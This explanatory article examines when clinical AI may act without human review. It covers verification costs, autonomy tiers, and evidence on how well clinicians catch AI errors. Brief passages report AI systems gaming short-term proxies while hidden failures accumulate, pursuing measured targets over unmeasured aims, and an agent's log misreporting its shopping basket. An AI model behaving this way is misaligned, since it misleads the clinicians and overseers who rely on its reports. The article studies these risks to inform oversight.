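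A supervised pilot is closer to real practice, but it relies on clinicians to judge the AI's decisions. If they are less accurate than the AI, they will mark some of its correct decisions as errors. Emanuel co-wrote both the licensing scheme and the argument that when an AI is better than doctors, their involvement makes its decisions worse. The two positions are compatible, because reviewers in a pilot could record their disagreement without changing the treatment, and a panel could examine the disputed cases later. The panel would still need to find out which decision was right, which may take days if a laboratory culture can confirm a suspected infection, but could take years if the AI reassured a patient about a small spot on the lung.

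Very low error rates also take many cases to establish. Suppose a developer claims the 99.9 percent accuracy in Emanuel's example. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be

0.999ⁿ,

which falls below 5 percent only when n reaches about 3,000. A board would therefore need to see some 3,000 verified decisions without a single error before it could be reasonably confident that the rate was lower than that. If each result takes three years, so does the pilot, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. If the board licensed the AI in the meantime, it would face two or three annual renewals before the first results came in.

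Complaints cannot fill the gap, because a family has no reason to complain about a death that they don't know was avoidable.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a broader objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, and he says they learned that doing better on a measured process does not necessarily mean providing better care. Many of the studies in which AI beats doctors also measure processes, such as taking a history, choosing tests, making a diagnosis or following a guideline. Ranji counts even a correct diagnosis as a process, which is reasonable because it helps the patient only if it leads to better treatment. He cites a trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure.

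Emanuel and colleagues could reply that the Kenyan AI only advised clinicians, who may have ignored good advice. They may be right, but finding out would require testing an AI that acts alone in similar clinics.

A better reply is that some processes do predict outcomes, as Ranji accepts. If trials have established that a drug prevents strokes, an examiner can check whether the AI prescribes it to the right patients, without waiting to count strokes. This works for common conditions with well-tested treatments, but poorly for patients the trials left out and for choices no trial has compared.

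The same objection applies to doctors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite estimates that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15 to 35 percent of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for them. But by Ranji's standard, these are also process measures. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. A rule that an AI must do at least as well as doctors do in practice therefore has no firm figure to compare the AI against.

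Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping a doctor in the loop to letting people drive when driverless cars would kill fewer people. Crashes are obvious at once, so regulators can compare crashes per mile for cars with and without drivers. In medicine, they have to wait for this year's missed cancers to appear before they can count them.

The strongest reply to Ranji is to turn the supervised pilot into a randomised trial. Researchers would randomly assign patients to AI alone, doctors alone or both together, and compare their outcomes. Ranji asks for real-world comparisons of this general kind, and Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics. A trial would also let researchers estimate the missing counterfactual for the group as a whole.

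Such trials can be large. Showing that an AI cuts deaths from 2 percent to 1.5 percent takes about 10,800 patients in each group, under the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Trials also can't finish until the outcome can be measured. In a diabetes trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, patients reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when an AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial could finish quickly because blood glucose responds within hours.

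A licensing board could let an AI act alone only where the board can measure the results. Bressman and colleagues would instead allow more autonomy for lower-risk functions. A wrong insulin dose can kill, but a sensor can reveal the problem the same day. A mistake in a summary of a patient's history looks minor and may never be discovered.

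## The case for letting autonomy follow how well a task can be checked

Some researchers would let an AI act alone on tasks where people can find its errors quickly and easily, and would involve people more as checking becomes harder. They prefer this to having a person approve every decision or licensing the AI as a whole. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls for standards of this kind, with thresholds for autonomy, rules for escalating cases and minimum conditions for meaningful human control.

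In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that how people delegate a task should depend on features including its verifiability and reversibility. They draw on contingency theory, a school of management research which holds that no organisational structure is best everywhere. Software can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. They also accept that closely monitoring an AI on a high-stakes task may cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

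Dividing a task that is hard to check may help. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", which *DelegateEval* (2026) describes as splitting a task repeatedly until a test, a proof or another suitable method can verify each part. A hospital might split a discharge summary into a medicines list, test results and an account of why the patient came in. Software can compare the medicines list with the pharmacy's records and the test results with the laboratory's, but a person still has to read the account. Even if all three parts are correct, the summary can be misleading if none of them mentions that the patient refused surgery.

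### Whether anyone can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reduce the graded position to two conditions. For a given task, let c_A be the cost of having an AI do it, w the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, c_H the cost of verifying the result and B the most that anyone would pay for verification. Automating the task is safe only if

c_A < w and c_H < B.

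Catalini and colleagues place a task in the "safe industrial zone" if an AI can do it more cheaply than a person and checking the AI's work is affordable. They worry most about the "runaway risk zone", where the AI is cheaper but checking is too expensive, because a business can save money there immediately while the errors stay hidden. People still do the remaining tasks more cheaply, whether or not verifying the results is affordable. One of their historical examples of production running ahead of verification is thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could establish its long-term side effects.

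They also give a formula for the cost of verification:

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is now the wage of the expert who checks, t is the time until the truth about the outcome emerges, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. With the same expert, a decision whose result takes three years costs 1,095 times as much to verify as one whose result arrives the next day, even if the expert spends five minutes on each. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting as a cost because the expert is responsible for any undiscovered mistake throughout that time. Experience lowers the cost, since a seasoned expert can often anticipate a result without waiting for it. But if wages rise faster than experience does, hiring a better expert makes verification more expensive.

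The model is theoretical, and it deals better with delay than with the other two obstacles. The facts behind a summary of a patient's record already exist, so on a strict reading t is zero and checking uses none of the budget, although reading the record may take an hour. When the counterfactual is missing, t is infinite and no budget is large enough. It would follow that a hospital could never safely automate a decision to withdraw life support. Many people would accept that conclusion, but it would also apply to every choice between two drugs unless a trial's average result counts as verification.

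The budget B depends partly on who is liable for mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to hire expert checkers where liability is high, as in health care, and to skip them where harms are spread thinly and penalties are weak. Even well-funded checkers will have to sample, because the number of AI decisions can grow much faster than the number of experts. In fields where results take years, Catalini and colleagues consider most work economically unverifiable and "dangerously easy to fake", because an AI can do well on short-term proxies while its failures stay hidden.

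### Grading the task

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, begin with the information a checker needs. One of their examples is an invented reference in a scientific paper. It looks just like a real one, so neither rereading the paper nor adding monitors that read the same paper will expose it, and somebody has to search the literature. Similarly, an AI's log may record that a patient has no allergies, but nobody can tell from the log alone whether that is true. Li and colleagues use "anchor" for any point where outside information or human judgement enters an automated process.

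Li and colleagues decide where the anchors belong by grading each stage of a task as high, medium or low on four dimensions. The first is verifiability, which is how far someone can check each output against the standard that matters. The second combines how many steps the chain has with how irreversible its actions are. The third is how far people dispute the goal, and the fourth is how much formal accountability the decision carries. They then describe five tiers and the grades typical of each.

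| Tier | Example | Verifiability | Length and irreversibility | Disputed goals | Accountability | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking a proof | High | Low | Low | Low to medium | Writing the specification and reviewing the checking software |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Preliminary risk screening | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Designing and running sampling audits |
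| 3. Long and open-ended | Driving a car | Low to medium | High | Medium | Medium to high | Handling exceptions, with checks before irreversible actions |
| 4. Goal-generating | Choosing policy goals | Not applicable | Medium | High | High | Setting and revising the goal |
| 5. Ending in accountability | Medical sign-off | Medium | High | Medium to high | High | Signing the final decision |

One task can belong to several tiers. Suppose an AI renews prescriptions. Software can compare each dose with the drug's label (Tier 1), pharmacists can audit a sample of renewals for patients who no longer need the drug (Tier 2), and the law may require a physician's signature (Tier 5).

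For long chains of steps, Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, a run of n steps is entirely correct with probability at least pⁿ. To keep that figure above a target τ, the run can be no longer than

ln τ / ln p,

rounded down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, this gives 13 steps. If the AI improves to p = 0.99, it gives 68, so a more reliable AI gains autonomy without anyone relaxing the standard.

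The checks must also work. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps with eight checkpoints and assume that each checkpoint corrects 99 percent of the faulty runs that reach it. The chance that at least one checkpoint leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8 percent. If the checkpoints correct only half of the faulty runs, the upper limit rises to 89 percent, which gives little assurance. A reviewer who lacks the ground truth is unlikely to come close to 99 percent.

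Medical sign-off falls in Tier 5, where Li and colleagues call for a final human signature if the governing rules require an answerable person. Autonomy therefore depends on the law as well as on how well the task can be checked. If a state licensed an AI to renew prescriptions, the reason for the signature could disappear even though nobody had become better at spotting bad renewals.

### Acting alone on some cases

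*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) applies the graded approach within a single task. Each case would take one of three paths: the AI decides alone, a clinician decides without the AI, or a clinician decides after seeing the AI's prediction. Hospitals and developers would agree beforehand on the rules for sorting cases, based on the type of task, the patient's clinical context, the stakes, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians.

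One worked example is COBIx, software that examines digital slides of biopsies from the large bowel. These biopsies make up about 10 percent of the tissue samples sent to laboratories, and 30 to 40 percent of them are normal. In the proposed workflow, the software first rejects blurred slides and slides with the wrong tissue. A pathologist reads samples from transplant patients with a suspected complication so rare that the software has not been trained to recognise it. The software sorts the remaining slides into normal and four kinds of abnormal. It issues a report by itself only if it confidently classifies the slide as normal and the doctor who took the biopsy also saw nothing abnormal in the bowel. A pathologist reads all the other sorted slides.

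The doctor's view of the bowel is useful because it doesn't depend on the slide. It provides a quick second opinion at no extra cost, and a pathologist can later reread a random sample of the slides that the software reported alone. However, the doctor cannot see a disease that leaves the bowel looking normal. The AI's confidence is also an imperfect guide, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. Jia and colleagues therefore want developers to calibrate the confidence scores, so that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right about 90 percent of the time. Calibration requires a set of cases with known answers.

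Jia and colleagues expect this arrangement to free pathologists for harder cases but warn against overestimating the savings. Normal slides are probably the quickest to read, so an AI that handles 30 percent of the slides saves less than 30 percent of the work. Trainees also learn from simple cases, and pathologists who rarely see a normal slide may lose their sense of what normal looks like and start diagnosing disease too often. Three of the researchers who contributed the biopsy example have ties to Histofy, which develops AI for pathology, and two of them are co-founders and shareholders.

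### Classifying each action

An AI agent may read a patient's record, propose a drug and order it, all within a minute. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, therefore classify each task together with the action the AI takes, in the workflow where it takes it. Their scheme, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026, has five levels:

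- A0: the AI provides information.
- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action, such as a drug order, and carries it out once a clinician has approved it for that patient.
- A3: it acts within set limits without approval for each case.
- A4: it manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

Moving from A2 to A3 replaces review before action with review after action or no review. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition.

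Liu and Liu want two documents for each use. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the AI may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" would link that authority to evidence from the place where the AI is used, and state the remaining risks. The hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action if the conditions that support it no longer held. Liu and Liu say A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some uses, and they do not treat A4 as a goal.

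Risk depends on the impact of a mistake as well as on the AI's autonomy, so *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* recommends grading the two separately. It compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for people joining a trial. An AI could produce both at the same level of autonomy, but a mistake in the explanation matters far more.

*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) requires both demonstrated competence and recoverability for machines that touch patients. Recoverability means that staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse the harm or compensate for it clinically, and that the possible harm has limits. If an AI that repositions patients in bed fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise it.

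An AI could move up the levels of autonomy as evidence accumulates. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes starting it on monitoring and alerts, then letting it make recommendations that people review, and only later allowing limited action in defined cases. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, calls for a register of every delegated task and uses records of error rates, review times and false acceptances to decide whether a task moves up or down. It also warns that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to "ratchet delegation upward", and recommends making it routine to move tasks back down.

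These schemes work well if errors come to light. But counting false acceptances, the errors that a reviewer approved, requires finding out later which approvals were wrong. An AI that screens for slow-growing cancers would either stay at its first level of autonomy for years or be given more autonomy based on proxy outcomes.

### When a review is worth its cost

Li and colleagues leave open whether intermediate checks are worth doing. A simple model, created for this reference with invented figures, can show what the answer depends on. It adds the reviewer's time to the earlier comparison of errors corrected with correct decisions spoiled.

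As before, e is the AI's error rate and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Let d be the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, L the loss from an uncorrected error, M the loss from a wrong override and r the cost of one review. Review pays when

e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × M > r.

Suppose the reviewer catches half the errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 1 percent of correct decisions (f = 0.01). An uncorrected error costs $10,000, a wrong override costs $2,000 and a review costs $40. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, the left side is

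0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 100 − 19.60 = 80.40,

or about $80 per decision, and the hospital should review. If the AI is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, the left side is 25 − 19.90, or about $5, and the hospital should not. The break-even error rate is about 1.2 percent.

Under the same model, it can make sense to delegate only some cases. Suppose the AI's overall error rate of 2 percent is an average over two groups. In 40 percent of cases it is confident and wrong only 0.2 percent of the time, and in the rest it is wrong 3.2 percent of the time. Reviewing every case yields a net benefit of about $40 per case, while reviewing only the less certain group yields about $60, averaged over all cases. But errors in the confident group may be much more harmful, for example because they are missed cancers. If such an error costs more than about $60,000, those cases need review too.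 This supports Jia and colleagues' view that delegation should not depend on the AI's confidence alone.

Each of the three obstacles affects a different part of the calculation. Outcome delay leaves e and d unknown. If the hospital knows only that the error rate is between 0.1 and 3 percent, the left side could be anywhere from about −$15 to $131. Over 10,000 decisions, reviewing everything could bring anything from a loss of about $550,000 to a gain of about $906,000, so the rule gives no single answer.

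But the hospital only needs to know whether the error rate is above or below 1.2 percent. About 250 verified decisions without an error would make it reasonably confident that the rate is lower. Collecting them may take a week or two if results arrive the next day. If results take three years, the hospital can test the AI on old cases with known outcomes, but its patients and equipment may have changed since then.

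A cautious hospital might review everything in the meantime, because at the extremes of that range, an unnecessary review loses $55 per decision, while skipping a needed one loses $91. But this assumes that the reviewer catches half the errors, which is also hard to establish when outcomes are delayed. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of them, review costs more than it saves at every error rate in the range. A detection rate that low is plausible. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) inferred a rate of about 9 percent for one clinician from data on 38 chest X-ray cases.

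A missing counterfactual leaves L unknown. When an AI wrongly recommends withdrawing life support, the loss may be small if the patient would have died within days anyway, but it is enormous if the patient would have recovered and lived for decades. With an error rate of 2 percent and the other figures unchanged, review is worth its cost once L exceeds about $6,000, but no hospital can observe L for a single patient. The hospital may not know which decisions to count as errors, so e is uncertain too. Doctors can estimate the average loss for a group of patients by running a trial, if they can do so ethically.

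More expensive checking raises r. If a review means reading a long record and costs $100 instead of $40, it no longer pays at an error rate of 2 percent, although the AI is as dangerous as before. Its mistakes still cost an average of $200 per decision at that rate, so the hospital should use it without review only if the alternatives, including doctors working without it, would cost more in time and errors combined.

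Hospitals can try to lower r by having other AI systems do most of the checking. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that inexpensive models sort the cases, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and people review only those that are still unresolved or especially risky. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence if the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks. In that case d falls along with the cost of review, and the hospital may notice only the lower cost.

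The model also assumes that reviewers do what the hospital wants. Huang and colleagues build a more detailed one in which workers choose how carefully to check, weighing the effort against their own gains and losses. Small differences in workers' skill, or in how much effort checking takes, can determine whether they check carefully or not at all. A better AI can also lead people who are poor at spotting errors to stop doing the work themselves and accept its answers unchecked, which can make the institution's results worse. One remedy they examine is to reward checking directly, where managers can observe it. In a hospital, that could mean paying reviewers for the time a review takes instead of the number of cases they approve.

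### Problems with grading by checkability

The grades are matters of judgement. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own, and Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same levels. There is some reason to doubt that they would. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified AI systems that carry out scientific research, and a second coder agreed with the first less often about a system's autonomy than about which materials its developers had released. In a hospital, the people who assign the grades may also have something to gain. A vendor could call prescription renewal highly verifiable because software can check the dose, while a pharmacist could call it hard to verify because nobody has asked whether the patient still needs the drug. Both would be right about part of the task. Classifying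 smaller actions helps, but somebody still has to decide which part matters most.

Giving AI more autonomy over work that is easy to check may also change what care hospitals provide. Automation makes tasks cheaper, so hospitals are likely to do more of them. An AI that adjusts blood pressure drugs produces a daily number that managers can report, but they have no such number for a long conversation about whether an elderly patient wants the drugs at all. Catalini and colleagues predict that AI systems will pursue measurable targets at the expense of aims that nobody has measured. Hospitals can limit this by auditing whether patients needed the automated care as well as whether the AI delivered it correctly, though need is usually harder to judge.

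Automation can also make work harder to check. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to verify work by doing it, so automating routine tasks reduces the supply of future experts. Jia and colleagues have the same concern about trainee pathologists. In the review-value model, d would fall and f would rise, and a hospital that had set the right level of autonomy would have to set it again.

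The most serious objection is that some tasks are hard to check where people most need help with them. Under the cost condition, a clinic without a radiologist should not let an AI read chest X-rays alone, so its patients fare no better than under a rule requiring a clinician to approve every reading. Greater need does not change this, because B measures what somebody will actually pay for checking, and a poor clinic can pay little.

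A supporter of graded autonomy can answer that the AI should be compared with the care these patients would otherwise receive. If they would receive none, a moderately accurate AI may be worth using without a reviewer for each case, provided that it has been tested on similar patients and serious errors can still be detected. Brown and Yamoah would also require buyers to confirm, before signing a contract, that the system allows review on request. This answer is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with the idea that checkability alone should determine autonomy, because the benefit of the task and the quality of the alternative also matter. A clinic with no specialist may have little data on either.

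## How well human reviewers catch AI errors, and what their checking costs

The calculations so far have used invented figures for how often reviewers correct an AI's errors, how often they overturn its correct decisions, and how long checking takes. Experiments can provide some real figures, although most researchers compared overall scores without counting the errors reviewers caught.

### People and AI together in 106 experiments

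*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that measured how well people, an AI, and the two together did the same task. A search of work published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 were suitable. These reported 106 experiments, which provided 370 comparisons. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

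They used Hedges' g to put such different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74 percent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can be true because an AI may help a weak performer without bringing that person up to the AI's level.

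The loss occurred mainly in decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 comparisons involved creation, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. Approving a diagnosis is a decision task, while drafting a reply to a patient is closer to creation.

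Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Emanuel and colleagues' argument for letting AI act alone rests on this second pattern. One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

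In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as a clinician does when approving an AI's recommendation. The results are therefore relevant to approval rules, but they varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall loss or gain among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Average scores also usually count all errors equally, however serious.

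The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing up the work instead of having a person redo the AI's part, but it is only a correlation, and the researchers checked their agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

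### Doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone

Several trials have made the same comparison using doctors and written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* tabulates the results of two trials led by Ethan Goh and one led by Daniel McDuff. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) later reused the cases and scoring from Goh's first trial.

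| Trial | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning; 50 doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 | Choosing tests and treatment; 92 doctors, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Including the right diagnosis in a list of ten; 20 doctors, a Google model | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | Diagnostic reasoning; 70 doctors, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

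In Goh's first trial, doctors could consult a model that scored 92 percent, yet they did barely better than doctors without it. Everett and colleagues thought the way doctors used the model might explain this. In their system, the doctor and the AI each analyse the case, and the software then lists where they agree and disagree and provides a critique of each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85 percent if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 percent if they gave their own first. Neither score differed significantly from the AI's. Part of the earlier shortfall therefore came from how doctors and the AI worked together, and better software could reduce it.

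The order affected the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when the AI went first, but 48 percent of the time when it saw the doctor's answer first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from an AI should probably hide the doctor's opinion from it. The AI's advice could also do harm. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8 percent.

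In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American doctors real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Doctors who could use GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but even with this newer model they scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. Because the doctors also knew things the AI had missed, including those recommendations would have made their answers better than both their own and the AI's.

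Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, found a larger benefit. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans that followed the guidelines in 50.5 percent of 200 cases. After they read a Google model's recommendations and revised their plans, the share rose to 70.0 percent. The revisions raised the grade of 25.5 percent of plans and lowered the grade of 3.0 percent. But no comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The scoring also rewarded long, complete plans, and more than half of the cases fell outside routine primary care.

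In a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, Feuerriegel and co-authors found that help from a language model modestly improved diagnostic accuracy on average (g = 0.20). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* and concluded that clinicians and AI together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow.

Pooling diagnoses can combine the strengths of doctors and AI without asking doctors to judge the AI's answers. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study in which researchers pooled separate diagnoses from doctors and language models. The pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone. But a doctor still has to work through the case independently, so pooling saves none of the doctor's time.

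These trials have important limits. Most used tidy written cases, which leave out whatever a doctor might learn by examining the patient. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, many of the doctors in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. The gap between assisted doctors and AI might narrow as doctors get more practice, or widen as models improve.

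The trials also provide little evidence about how well doctors catch errors. When a model scores 92 percent and doctors who use it score 76 percent, the doctors are mostly failing to take good advice. Researchers have to deliberately give doctors bad advice to learn how they respond to it.

### What happens when the advice is deliberately wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

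| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of the AI's errors that readers corrected, a figure hospitals rarely have. Even the most experienced group failed to correct more than half. The middle column shows that readers also moved away from a correct suggestion about a fifth of the time. Under the costs assumed in the earlier review-value model, and with an AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time, that rate of wrong overrides would make review a net loss even if the reviewer caught every error. The comparison is rough because a change of one category doesn't always affect what happens to the patient.

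In real use, reviewers might do better than these radiologists, who worked outside their usual routine and had been given a reason to trust the software. They might also do worse, because 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, and errors that common should be easier to notice than rare ones. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this. Recruiters who received better AI advice read résumés less carefully and did worse than those who received deliberately imperfect advice.

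Other experiments with clinicians found similar harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes one with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning.

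*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians rejected the wrong label in about three quarters of cases, far more often than the radiologists who graded mammograms rejected errors. They accepted it in the other quarter, and 10 percent of all cases led to unnecessary drugs. One likely reason for the difference is that a doctor can see from the tracing whether the rhythm is irregular, while grading a mammogram takes more judgement.

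There is also some evidence that doctors don't simply copy an AI in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information for specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a specialist's notes whether the specialist had received this help, and it did little better than chance. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how many the specialists would have caught.

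### Reviewers who never learn the result

Some reviewers had far more experience than others, and experience helped in the mammogram study. Whether experience makes someone a good judge depends partly on what the job lets them learn. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

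Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who see a patient's blood pressure fall within minutes if they give too much of a drug, with radiologists, who may never learn that they missed a tumour.

Delayed outcomes make it harder for reviewers to learn to catch errors, as well as harder to evaluate the AI. A radiologist who approves the results of screening software learns to recognise missed cancers from the same outcomes that the hospital needs to evaluate the software. If the AI starts making a new kind of mistake, such as overlooking tumours in images from a new scanner, neither the radiologist nor the hospital has had a chance to learn from it before those outcomes arrive.

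Radiologists can still learn about cancers that take years to appear, because they train on old images with known outcomes. This training may be why experience helped in Dratsch's study. A hospital could give its reviewers similar practice by adding old cases with known answers to their queue and telling them afterwards what they missed. It could also use these cases to measure how many errors they catch. But the practice would prepare them best for mistakes that resemble old ones.

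Supporters of clinician approval can reply that doctors can recognise many errors without waiting for the outcome. A doctor can see at once that an AI has recommended penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, mixed up two patients, or ignored a patient's refusal of surgery. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, a doctor rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

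Reviewers don't always catch the errors they are able to catch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that documentation improved in the studies they pooled, but factual error rates stayed at around 26 to 36 percent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people supervise an AI agent that was ordering a pizza. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping basket, and one participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In a harder task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The information participants needed was available, but they had to check the source instead of the agent's account of it.

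The reply therefore supports giving the reviewer a narrower job. A doctor who checks allergies, identity and the patient's wishes can be useful even when the outcome is years away. The same doctor's opinion about whether a small lump will become dangerous deserves less trust, unless it rests on studies that followed similar lumps. Kahneman and Klein similarly observed that professionals can have expertise in some parts of their work and none in others.

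### When an explanation lets someone check the answer

If reviewers need to look at the source, software could help by showing them where to look. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Explaining how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough to let them do that.

In their example, an AI says whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws a path, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. The time this takes grows with the length of the path, not the number of wrong turns in the maze. Computer scientists call such a proof a certificate. Similarly, finding a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so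 that no connected points match can take an enormous amount of time, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

Fok and Weld collected results for 29 experimental tasks. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other 24, which included bail decisions, lending and sepsis treatment, the explanations mostly showed which factors had influenced the AI. People working with the AI beat both the person and the AI alone in only three of these tasks, and in those three, showing just the AI's answer and its confidence also worked. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published.

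An AI can prove that a maze has a way out by drawing the path, but if it answers that there is none, it has no path to draw. The same problem arises in medicine. An AI that reports a tumour can mark its position on the scan, but if it reports that the scan is normal, it has nothing to mark, and the reviewer has to search the whole image.

A quoted line in a patient's record is the closest medical equivalent to a drawn path. If an AI writes that the patient is allergic to penicillin and links to a note from 2019, the reviewer can open the note and read the sentence in a few seconds. This verifies what the note contains, but not whether the patient has the allergy.

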